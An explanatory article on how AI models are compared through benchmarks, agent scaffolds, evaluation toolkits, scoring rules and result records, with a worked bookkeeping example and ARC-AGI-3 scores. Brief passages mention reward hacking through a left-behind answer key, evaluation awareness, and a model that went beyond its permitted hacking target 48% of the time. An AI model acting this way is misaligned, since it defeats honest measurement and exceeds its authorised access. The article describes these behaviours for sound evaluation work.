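# Shared evaluation frameworks for comparing AI models, and who controls them

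## What it takes to compare two AI models

Developers, governments and companies that buy AI services compare AI models mainly by giving them the same tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, and its result is usually a percentage. An evaluation toolkit is software that sends a benchmark's tasks to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. An evaluation is first-party if the developer tests its own model and third-party if an outside organisation tests it. Launch announcements, leaderboards, purchasing decisions and safety assessments all use the resulting scores, which readers tend to treat as properties of the models.

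In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in one configuration and 99.9% in another.

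The model was the same in both. What changed was mostly the agent scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize printed the whole grid, so a reader can hold one setting fixed and vary the other:

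| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

At maximum effort, changing only the scaffold makes a 36-point difference, and the Provider Adapter run also cost less at every effort level. OpenAI had reported the reason about five weeks earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored unexpectedly low. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings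 raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, a model from its rival Anthropic, and mentioned the change of scaffold only in a footnote. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, describes how widely the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% then spread, including in her own outlet. Sol's figure came from the Standard scaffold, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold, which is still a very large improvement. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is harder to interpret, because Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 running inside it. A toolmaker's test of its own product is weak evidence for a ranking, but it suggests that Opus 5 could score well above 30.2%.

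In ARC Prize's view, one of its two scaffolds measures how models compare through a shared interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two kinds of result.

### One question through a whole test

The scaffold is only one part of a test setup. Suppose a benchmark of 200 bookkeeping tasks includes this one: "The attached file lists a shop's 3,000 orders for 2025. How much did the shop refund in March?" The correct answer is €412.50.

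The **task** is the question together with the file and the reference answer. Tasks for agents, which are models that act in several steps with tools, contain more. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a benchmark of command-line work. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a software environment and a test script. Whether the refund question belongs in the benchmark depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or behaviour its makers claim it measures. The question may measure skill with files more than understanding of accounts.

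Tasks also change. If the maintainers discover that the file lists one refund twice and correct it, older scores refer to a different test. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show what each change requires. A new first digit means that everyone must rerun their models, a new second digit means regrading stored outputs, and a new third digit leaves old scores standing. Version 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and dropped eight, two of them because every model of the latest generation solved them five times out of five. A whole benchmark reaches saturation when leading models score too high for it to separate them.

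The toolkit then wraps the question in a **prompt**, perhaps with an instruction such as "Think step by step" or "Reply with a number only". Epoch AI found that four toolkits each presented GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, differently. Their default temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, ranged from 0 to 1. Such differences have fairly little effect on short question-and-answer tests. One open model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance can produce on 198 questions, and the GPQA scores that developers publish match independent runs.

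The **model version and serving platform** also affect the results. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some of them cut responses short or allowed less output than they advertised. A response cut short could leave one of the shop's refund calculations unfinished, and the toolkit would mark it wrong. Epoch AI also found that one host didn't pass the reasoning-effort setting on to the model. The software that connects to the model matters too. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the common standard one.

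Given only a prompt, the model must read 3,000 rows and add them up without running any code. An **agent scaffold** lets it write a short program to do this instead. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

The **budget** is the tokens (small pieces of text), attempts, time or money a model may spend on a task. The machine on which the agent works sets a further limit, which few people thought to report. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model with one scaffold on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six hardware allowances. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with the recommended memory and processing power strictly enforced. Raising the allowance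 to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Raising it further let the agent succeed with methods that need more memory and processing power. In the shop example, under a tight memory limit, an agent that begins by installing a large data-analysis library might run out of memory before it opens the file, while one that writes ten lines of plain code gets the answer.

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, scaffold and budget to get the best performance a model can give. In its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, warns against doing this tuning on the questions used for the final score, because the setup may then fit those questions and little else.

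If the model answers "412.5", a **scoring rule** that requires the exact characters "412.50" fails it. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, would probably pass it, but might also pass "about €410". The International Network therefore advises testers to check judge models against human graders on a sample. Rules can also fail good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and failed the task as written.

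A correct answer can also mislead. The model may have seen the question in its training data or looked up the answer online during the test, which is called contamination. It may have opened an answer key left in the folder, which is a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. It may also have noticed that the shop looks invented and recognised that it was being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters most in tests of behaviour.

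A model rarely gives the same output twice, so testers repeat each question and choose how to combine the results. Suppose a model is right on 75% of tries, each independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in three tries (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 is more useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, and pass^3 to a shop that needs its books right every month. Even the score on a whole benchmark varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a score from one run per task shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked.

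The last step is the **report**, which tends to leave out most of these choices. For example, each score in OpenAI's launch table is the highest at any effort level, and Constantin notes that the company revised five published metrics after launch. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each result, covering who ran the test, which model they accessed and how, the settings, what the metric means and, where possible, every individual output. It cites LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark from two different toolkits.

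### Why "harness" means two things

Many sources use "harness" to mean the evaluation toolkit, and many use it to mean the agent scaffold. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the toolkit, calling the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how". ARC Prize and OpenAI use it for the scaffold. Anthropic uses it for both, defining an "evaluation harness" and an "agent harness (or scaffold)" a few lines apart.

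The confusion arises because both programs call a model repeatedly and handle what comes back. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a broad use of "harness", which covers everything in an agent except the model, and a narrow one, which covers only the loop that calls the model and runs its tools. In the narrow usage, "scaffold" covers the instructions and tool descriptions. Here, "scaffold" always means everything in an agent except the model, and "toolkit" means the software that runs and scores the test.

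### Capability, conduct and compliance

The refund question tests capability, or what a model can do. People also compare models on safety conduct, or what they tend to do, and on compliance, or whether they meet a stated requirement. OpenAI's launch page covers all three. For capability, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. For conduct, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. For compliance, OpenAI judged that Astra's hacking ability reaches the "Critical" threshold in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI therefore presents the same skill as both a selling point and a reason for restrictions.

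Capability, conduct and compliance require different evidence. One success under favorable conditions is enough to show that a model can do something. Evidence about conduct has to show how often a model behaves a certain way in realistic circumstances, and a setup tuned for peak performance may provide little of it. Compliance depends on how the requirement is worded and who decides whether a result satisfies it.

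Buyers and governments rely mostly on capability results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Governments sometimes use a composite index, a single number that combines results from several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks for its index. 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reports that South Korea used the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis in assessing candidates for its national AI model programme, although the entrant with the highest index score was eliminated in the overall assessment. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra and Sol the same score of 61 on that index, although their scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ widely.

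Results about a model's conduct matter to customers who give an agent access to their email and files, and to developers deciding which safeguards a release needs. Regulators and the developers who must answer to them need compliance results. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal validity and external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions).

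### From shared tests to shared software

Early on, each research group evaluated models with its own scripts, and outsiders had trouble reproducing the results. GLUE, published in 2018, gave researchers a common set of language-understanding tasks and a common way to score them. MLPerf, from the same year, standardized how to measure the speed of the hardware and software that train and run models. Later, a single general-purpose language model could attempt hundreds of benchmarks, and nobody wanted to write new code for each one. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built an evaluation toolkit called the lm-evaluation-harness, and Stanford University researchers built another, HELM, which assesses models along several dimensions at once.

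The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released its toolkit Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Within months, the institute added a library of ready-made benchmarks, and Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reported that Inspect had more than 50 contributors, including leading AI developers and other countries' institutes. Epoch AI now runs its own evaluations on Inspect. There is still no single standard, though. Zhao and colleagues found 57 toolkits in active use across machine learning.

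### Who is able to build the tools

Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs but no organisation has enough incentive to build alone. Model developers come closest to having both the incentive and the means. They know how their own interfaces behave. They can also reserve hardware for testing, which Anthropic says outside evaluators cannot easily do. The discoveries about discarded reasoning and memory limits both came from companies whose own models were on the leaderboards, and both were useful. ARC Prize's own runs confirmed the first, and Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for setting resource limits.

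OpenAI ends its post on ARC-AGI-3 by advising anyone who compares models to rely on tests that use its recommended settings, which are features of its own products. The engineer who wrote Anthropic's study also ran the calibration experiments for Terminal-Bench 4.0, and grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI helped to pay for the leaderboard runs that rank those companies' models. None of this shows that anyone distorted a result. The difficulty is stewardship, the responsibility for maintaining an evaluation tool and deciding how it changes. Everyone needs shared tools, but the organisations best able to build them, and in some cases the ones that own them, make the models being tested.

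## Software that runs and records the same test on many models

To put the refund question to ten models, a tester could write ten short programs, one for each developer's interface, but small differences between the programs would affect the scores. An evaluation toolkit replaces the ten programs with a single description of the test and a setting that names the model. Its defaults also determine many details of the test that the tester may never have considered, and these defaults vary between toolkits.

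### The refund question in Inspect

Inspect, a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations and built-in connections to more than 20 model providers. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver that answers each question, and a scorer that grades the answer.

The dataset is a table with one row per question. Each row holds the input shown to the model and the target, which is the reference answer. For the refund question, the target is "412.50", and the row also lists the file of orders. Real datasets rarely arrive in this form. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* gives the example of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that stores each correct answer as a number. A few lines of code turn 0 into A, 1 into B and so on. The code also shuffles the options in a repeatable random order and updates the target letter to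 match. If the conversion were off by one, the toolkit would grade every answer against the wrong option and report a low score without an error message.

The solver covers everything between the question and the answer. The simplest solver calls the model once. Others add instructions or provide a hint on request. For an agent, the solver is the scaffold: the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. In the tutorial's hacking exercise, the model gets up to three submissions and 30 messages. Being allowed to try again after a wrong answer makes the test easier, so any report of the score should include both limits. The solver can also be a finished product, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the model under test. The tutorial's sample command runs Claude Code with an OpenAI model.

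The model connection translates Inspect's requests into the form each provider expects. Changing one name on the command line reruns the whole test on another model, and a single command can run every task on every model and resume after an interruption. Connections cause much of the everyday trouble with toolkits. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 problem reports about the toolkits in their study, and 41.4% concerned the stage that loads models, datasets and judge models. Failed logins, changed addresses, usage limits and similar trouble with remote models made up almost half of the model-loading problems. Only 8.3% of all the reports were about scoring errors. Scoring probably goes wrong more often than that share indicates, because a failed login stops the run, while a faulty scoring rule may only shift a number by a few points. Few toolkits help catch such shifts. In the study, 22.8%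 quantify the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% warn when a score drops between runs.

Agents also need a sandbox, an isolated environment where code written by the model can't damage the tester's computer. Inspect's sandbox is often a container, a package that holds a small operating system and the programs and files a task needs. In the refund task, Inspect copies the file of orders into the container and runs the model's commands there.

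The scorer then compares the output with the target. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* lists more than ten rules for this, and the choice of rule can change the score even when a question has one correct number. Suppose the target is "412.50" and three models answer "412.5", "The shop refunded €412.50 in March" and "Either €412.50 or €430.00". The first two are right and the third hedges. A rule that checks for "412.50" anywhere in the output fails the first answer and passes the other two. A rule that requires the target at the end of the output fails all three. An option that compares numbers instead of text would accept "412.5".

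Inspect can use a judge model to grade open-ended answers. Unless the tester names a judge, the model under test grades its own answers. A tester who compares ten models this way therefore has ten different graders, but can use the same grader for all ten by adding one setting.

Inspect writes a log for every run, even a failed one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log records the task, the model, the solver's steps and settings, the tokens used, and the input, output, target and score for each question. It also keeps the raw request and reply for the first few calls to each model, so the tester can check that the provider received the intended settings. An empty answer and a wrong answer both score zero, but the log shows which one the model gave. A companion program uses a model to search finished transcripts for refusals, broken environments and signs of evaluation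 awareness. It could distinguish a model that refused to open customer records from one that added up the refunds incorrectly.

Testers can correct scores after a run, for example if they find a bug in the judge model. Inspect's editing function keeps the old score, the editor's name and the reason, and recalculates the average. Inspect's documentation also explains how to open a log, change it and save it, which bypasses the editing function. The edit history therefore helps honest colleagues follow the changes, but it doesn't prove that nobody altered the file.

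### How other toolkits differ

EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* explains that a task in the lm-evaluation-harness is usually a configuration file with a template that turns each row of a dataset into a prompt. The toolkit sends one or more requests to the model, cleans up the responses, scores them, merges repeated runs and averages the results. EleutherAI publishes the prompts and gives tasks version numbers. But testers can switch a task to another prompt format when they start a run, so a task's name doesn't fully identify the prompt.

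HELM records each run in several files. One holds the setup, including the prompt settings and metrics. Others hold the requests and responses, the scores for each example, and the averages. Stanford has released these records for many models, so outsiders can compare their own runs with the official ones example by example.

Harbor describes itself as a framework for evaluating and optimizing agents and models in container environments. Containers suit tasks like those in Terminal-Bench because a test script can check what the agent did to the files, so the wording of its final message matters less. In a container version of the refund task, the agent could be told to save the amount in a file, and the script could then check that number. This approach works for tasks with a checkable result but is little use for grading the quality of advice.

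### Option probabilities and written answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A toolkit can use these probabilities to grade a multiple-choice question without having the model generate any text. It can also have the model generate a response and then search it for an answer.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates how the two methods can disagree. Suppose the correct option is C, and the model gives these probabilities for the next token (the numbers are invented):

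| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Zygote" | 40% |
| C | 22% |
| A | 10% |
| B | 8% |
| D | 5% |
| anything else | 15% |

A toolkit that compares only the four answer letters finds that C is the most likely and marks the answer correct. A toolkit that takes the most likely token overall gets "Zygote", which isn't one of the options, and marks the answer wrong. The first method measures only which option the model rates most likely, while the second also measures whether the model follows the test's format. Testers usually reduce the difference by putting a few solved questions in the prompt to show the model that the answer should be a letter.

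A third method compares the probabilities of the complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". For each answer, the toolkit adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. These logarithms are negative, so each additional token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If the correct answer above has a total of −8 and a short wrong one, "A. The heart", has −6, the wrong answer scores higher. Dividing by length reverses the result, because the correct answer has 29 characters and averages −0.28 per character, while the wrong one has 12 and averages −0.50.

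The unit used to measure length also affects scores, because models split text into tokens in different ways. If two models gave every possible sentence the same probability but split it differently, dividing by the number of tokens could still give them different scores. EleutherAI therefore divides by the number of bytes used to store the text, which doesn't depend on the model. Its toolkit reports accuracy with and without this correction.

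Each of these methods can bias the results. Hugging Face notes that comparing only the letters may help weak models too much, because it rules out every answer except the four options. Scoring written answers is closer to how people use chatbots, but it may fail a correct answer that is in an unexpected format. Companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal the probabilities, so comparisons that include those models usually have to rely on written answers.

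### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

These choices explain the two scores of LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023. The benchmark was MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard on top of the lm-evaluation-harness, and readers noticed that LLaMA 65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, HELM, and the lm-evaluation-harness as it stood in January 2023. Six of the models show the pattern:

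| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The three programs used the same questions, each with five solved examples, but their prompts differed slightly. HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness put "Question:" before each question, for instance, and the lm-evaluation-harness left out the line that names the subject. Their scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, HELM checked the letter that the model produced, and the lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers.

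Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring separately. But HELM and the original code differ in both, and their scores in the table are never more than 2.4 points apart for any of the eight models. The "Zygote" problem must therefore have been rare once the models had seen five examples, and scoring complete answers is the most likely cause of the 15-point drop.

Scoring complete answers lowered the scores of the strongest models but raised those of GPT-NeoX 20B and Falcon 7B, which score about as well as random guessing (25%) on the other two programs. These weaker models may assign a higher probability to some correct answers without having learned to match them to a letter. The ranking changed as a result, with LLaMA 65B leading on the original code and HELM but Falcon 40B leading on the lm-evaluation-harness.

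Contributors to the lm-evaluation-harness then changed its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun its leaderboard. The change made new scores comparable with Meta's but not with older scores from the same toolkit. To interpret an MMLU score from 2023, a reader needs to know which version of the toolkit produced it.

### One loss and two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Engineers often use it to check how much damage they did by compressing a model. It starts from the total loss *L*, which is the sum of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The toolkit divides *L* by the length of the text and raises *e* to the result:

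- perplexity per token = *e*^(*L* / number of tokens)
- perplexity per word = *e*^(*L* / number of words)

Batzner and colleagues compared per-token and per-word perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the same total loss, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. These figures imply the model splits an average word into about 1.28 tokens. A 1,000-word passage would have about 1,280 tokens and a total loss of about 2,174. Dividing that loss by the number of tokens gives about 1.70, and *e*^1.70 is 5.47. Dividing it by the number of words gives 2.174, and *e*^2.174 is 8.79.

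An engineer could easily confuse perplexity per token with perplexity per word. The evaluation scripts published with GPTQ and SpinQuant, two compression methods, report perplexity per token, while the lm-evaluation-harness reports it per word and per byte. If the engineer compressed Llama-2-7B without any loss of quality, measured a per-word perplexity of 8.79 with the lm-evaluation-harness and compared it with a published per-token figure of 5.47, the compression would seem to have made the model much worse.

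Whether perplexity is measured per token or per word also changes comparisons between models. For OPT-6.7B, an older model, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only about 1.05 tokens per word. OPT's perplexity is twice as high as Llama's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word. Llama splits the text into more tokens, each easier to predict, so the per-token figures exaggerate its lead.

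### What happened when researchers reran HELM

LLaMA's two scores came from different programs, but Batzner and colleagues tested whether the same program gives the same result twice. They reran three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each individual score with Stanford's official record. To check that the questions were the same, they computed a digital fingerprint of each prompt and its correct answer. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

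The other three combinations all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the new run each had 1,000 examples, numbered identically, but none of the examples were the same. Matching them by number would have hidden the problem. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws a random sample from it, using a fixed seed (a starting number) so that everyone gets the same sample. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The researchers confirmed this by installing the old version, which reproduced the official examples.

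The largest disagreement among the matched combinations was Pythia's result on a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. In the official record, all of Pythia's answers are empty and score zero. HELM cut each response at the first line break, and all of Pythia's responses began with one, so the zero doesn't measure its reasoning. In the new run, the answers weren't empty and some earned points. The official run apparently used a commercial hosting service, while the new one used a local copy of the model.

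On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each of the three models. Some disagreement is normal because the recipe samples answers at random. If a model has probability *p* of earning a point, two independent runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is about 92% when *p* is 4%. Two runs of a model that nearly always fails will agree nearly all the time, so 92% agreement doesn't prove that the test was reproduced carefully. Differences in difficulty between the questions push agreement higher. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the official files hold one answer per question and the new ones five.

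Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia. The researchers suspect that the software that ran the model caused them, but they couldn't rule out differences in the model files or in numerical precision. Open models, short questions, a public recipe and published outputs made this reproduction easier. An outsider who wants to check a closed model's score may have none of these.

### A common format for results

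The researchers could make this comparison because they had first converted both sets of results to the standard record that they propose in *Every Eval Ever*. It can hold results from toolkits, leaderboards and papers alike, and it has five blocks:

1. **Source:** who produced the result, whether that was the model's developer or an outsider, and whether the record comes from an actual run or from a published document.
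2. **Model:** its name and developer, and the hosting service or local software that ran it.
3. **Configuration:** settings such as temperature and the maximum length of an answer. If a setting is unknown, the record leaves it blank instead of assuming a default.
4. **Results:** the score, its uncertainty and the meaning of the metric. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, and poor on a coding test.
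5. **Individual examples (optional):** the prompts, outputs and scores, and for agents every tool call. Researchers can use these to find broken questions or to estimate difficulty with methods such as item response theory.

Converters translate the logs of Inspect, HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness into this format, and volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards. The conversion involves some guesswork. Inspect's logs, for example, name models in several ways, and the converter has to infer which company hosted the model. If the lm-evaluation-harness converter finds no numerical score for a test question, it records a zero and marks the answer as wrong, so a missing score looks like a failure in the converted file.

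A validation program checks that each new record has the required fields and the right types of data. Nobody can change a record after the project accepts it, because studies may already rely on it. A contributor who spots a mistake adds a corrected record that points to the old one, or marks the old one as retracted. LLaMA 65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8 both count as valid, and each record lists the toolkit used.

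The core maintainers decide contested questions. They try to reach consensus on changes to the format, and record dissenting views if they have to vote. But they don't decide which of two properly conducted tests is correct. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had tested its agent with an outdated toolkit, the maintainers would keep the leaderboard's result, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one. Nobody had disputed a record when the paper appeared, so this procedure was untested.

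In May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs would cost about $370,000 at the prices of a high-end model, assuming short questions, and far more with agents. The model count may be too high, because the paper's list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and another for human test-takers. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers.

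The collection is most useful as evidence of what people leave out when they report a score. Pythia's empty answers show why the serving platform matters, but if each of the 31 formats counts equally, the platform appears in 27% of rows on average. The temperature and the maximum output length each appear in 23%. If each result counts equally, the platform is missing from about 98% of them, because the largest sources rarely give it.

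### Evaluation Cards

A policy adviser who looks up a score is unlikely to notice that a field is blank. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that points out such gaps. The website combines records from *Every Eval Ever* with benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and code repositories. It also merges different spellings of a model's name and traces each score to a particular test. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

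Each card has four signals, which Reuel and colleagues also calculated for the whole collection of about 102,000 results:

| Signal | What it checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Are the temperature and output limit recorded, and for agents also the toolkit, plan and limits? | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description does the benchmark have? | 10.7% for the median benchmark |
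| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the result, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have one reporting party |
| Comparability | Do scores differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters? | 51.9% of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric |

The last figure depends heavily on what is counted and may overstate how often independent checks disagree. Among all model-benchmark pairs with scores reported by more than one party, only 7.2% have scores that differ by more than 5%. That threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can produce a larger gap on a benchmark as short as GPQA Diamond.

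The collection has results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records included none. Some of the missing settings may appear in a footnote or a long technical report that the converters missed, but a reader who relies on the collection can't find out how the developers ran those tests.

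The website names the missing settings for researchers and describes them in plain sentences for other readers, for example by saying that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or set a passing mark, so the only penalty for a developer that leaves out its settings is that the gap is visible.

### Limits of a common format

A common format can reveal that two results disagree without showing why. The converted records in *Every Eval Ever* showed that Pythia's official answers were empty, but they didn't contain the details of the hosting service. The researchers could find the cause only because HELM's original files and source code were still available.

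The format also depends on the honesty of the people who use it. The validation program can check that a score is a number, but not that the test took place. A false score with every field filled in would pass validation, while an honest score copied from an old paper would have many blanks. Contributors themselves state whether they work for the model's developer. If a developer runs a test ten times and submits only the best result, the submission won't show the other nine runs.

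Better records also can't make a benchmark measure the right thing. From the records of LLaMA 65B's two scores, a buyer could see that one toolkit graded answer letters and the other graded complete answers, but the buyer would still have to decide which method is more relevant to the work the model will do.

Participation is voluntary, and outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. They can rerun an open model and record every setting. But only the company can supply the missing information for a score it obtained with an unreleased version of its model or a private scaffold.

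## Equal conditions or each model's best performance

Even if testers record every setting, they still have to decide whether to give all the models the same prompt, scaffold and budget or tune the setup for each one. Using the same setup makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but that setup may suit one of them better. Tuning each setup separately shows what each model can do, but it compares whole systems, so a higher score may come from a better scaffold or more hours of tuning.

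Suppose the scaffold for the bookkeeping benchmark lets a model read a spreadsheet 100 rows at a time but not run code. One model correctly adds up the refunds in all 3,000 orders. Another, which is better at programming, loses the running total halfway through. A shop that plans to let its agent run code learns little from this result. But if the tester gives only the second model a command line and it wins, nobody can tell how much of the win is due to the model rather than the command line.

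### The rule for scoring and the rule for prompts

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats scoring outputs separately from generating them. The network says scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Inspect breaks this rule by default, because it has each model grade its own open-ended answers.

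How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the tester wants to learn. Testers should hold other factors constant if they want to isolate the effect of one, but should look for conditions that suit the model if they want to know what it can do. Results from a prompt that works badly with a model show little about what it could do with a better one.

Tuning leaves fewer questions for the final score. The network suggests a small set for exploring, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. Of the 200 bookkeeping tasks, a tester might explore with 4, tune on 146 and keep 50 for the final score. A score from 50 tasks has about twice the random error of a score from 200, so setting tasks aside for tuning makes small differences between models harder to detect.

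The network also asks testers to record every change they try, including the settings they discard, with their reasons and the effect on the results. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether one model had two rounds of tuning and another had fifty.

### Three claims and the setup each needs

The network's guidance leaves tests of agents and of safeguards mostly to other documents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers both, and matches the setup to the claim that a tester wants to make:

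| Claim | Setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong elicitation:** this system can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the tuning advice followed, the tokens, cost and time, and why the setup fits the claim |
| **Controlled comparison:** system A does better than system B in a shared setup | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance | The tasks, tools, scoring, scaffold, budget, cost and known limitations |
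| **Safeguard robustness:** the protections withstand a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack that the attacker in question could mount | The behaviour tested, the safeguards in place, the attack strategy and scaffold, and the effort allowed |

A result that supports one of these claims may not support another. A model's failure in a plain shared scaffold counts in a controlled comparison but doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the record, so a scaffold without this feature would understate its ability. In a safeguard test, an attack that is too weak makes the protections look better than they are, and an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

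A fixed set of scaffolds is a compromise. A tester could run every model in the same three scaffolds and publish all the scores, so that no model's results depend on a single interface. OpenAI suggests its own coding agent, Codex, as one possible shared scaffold.

OpenAI also asks testers who compare systems with separately optimised setups to say so. Its own launch table for GPT-6 Astra, later the same year, disclosed this only in a footnote.

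### When a shared scaffold suits one model better

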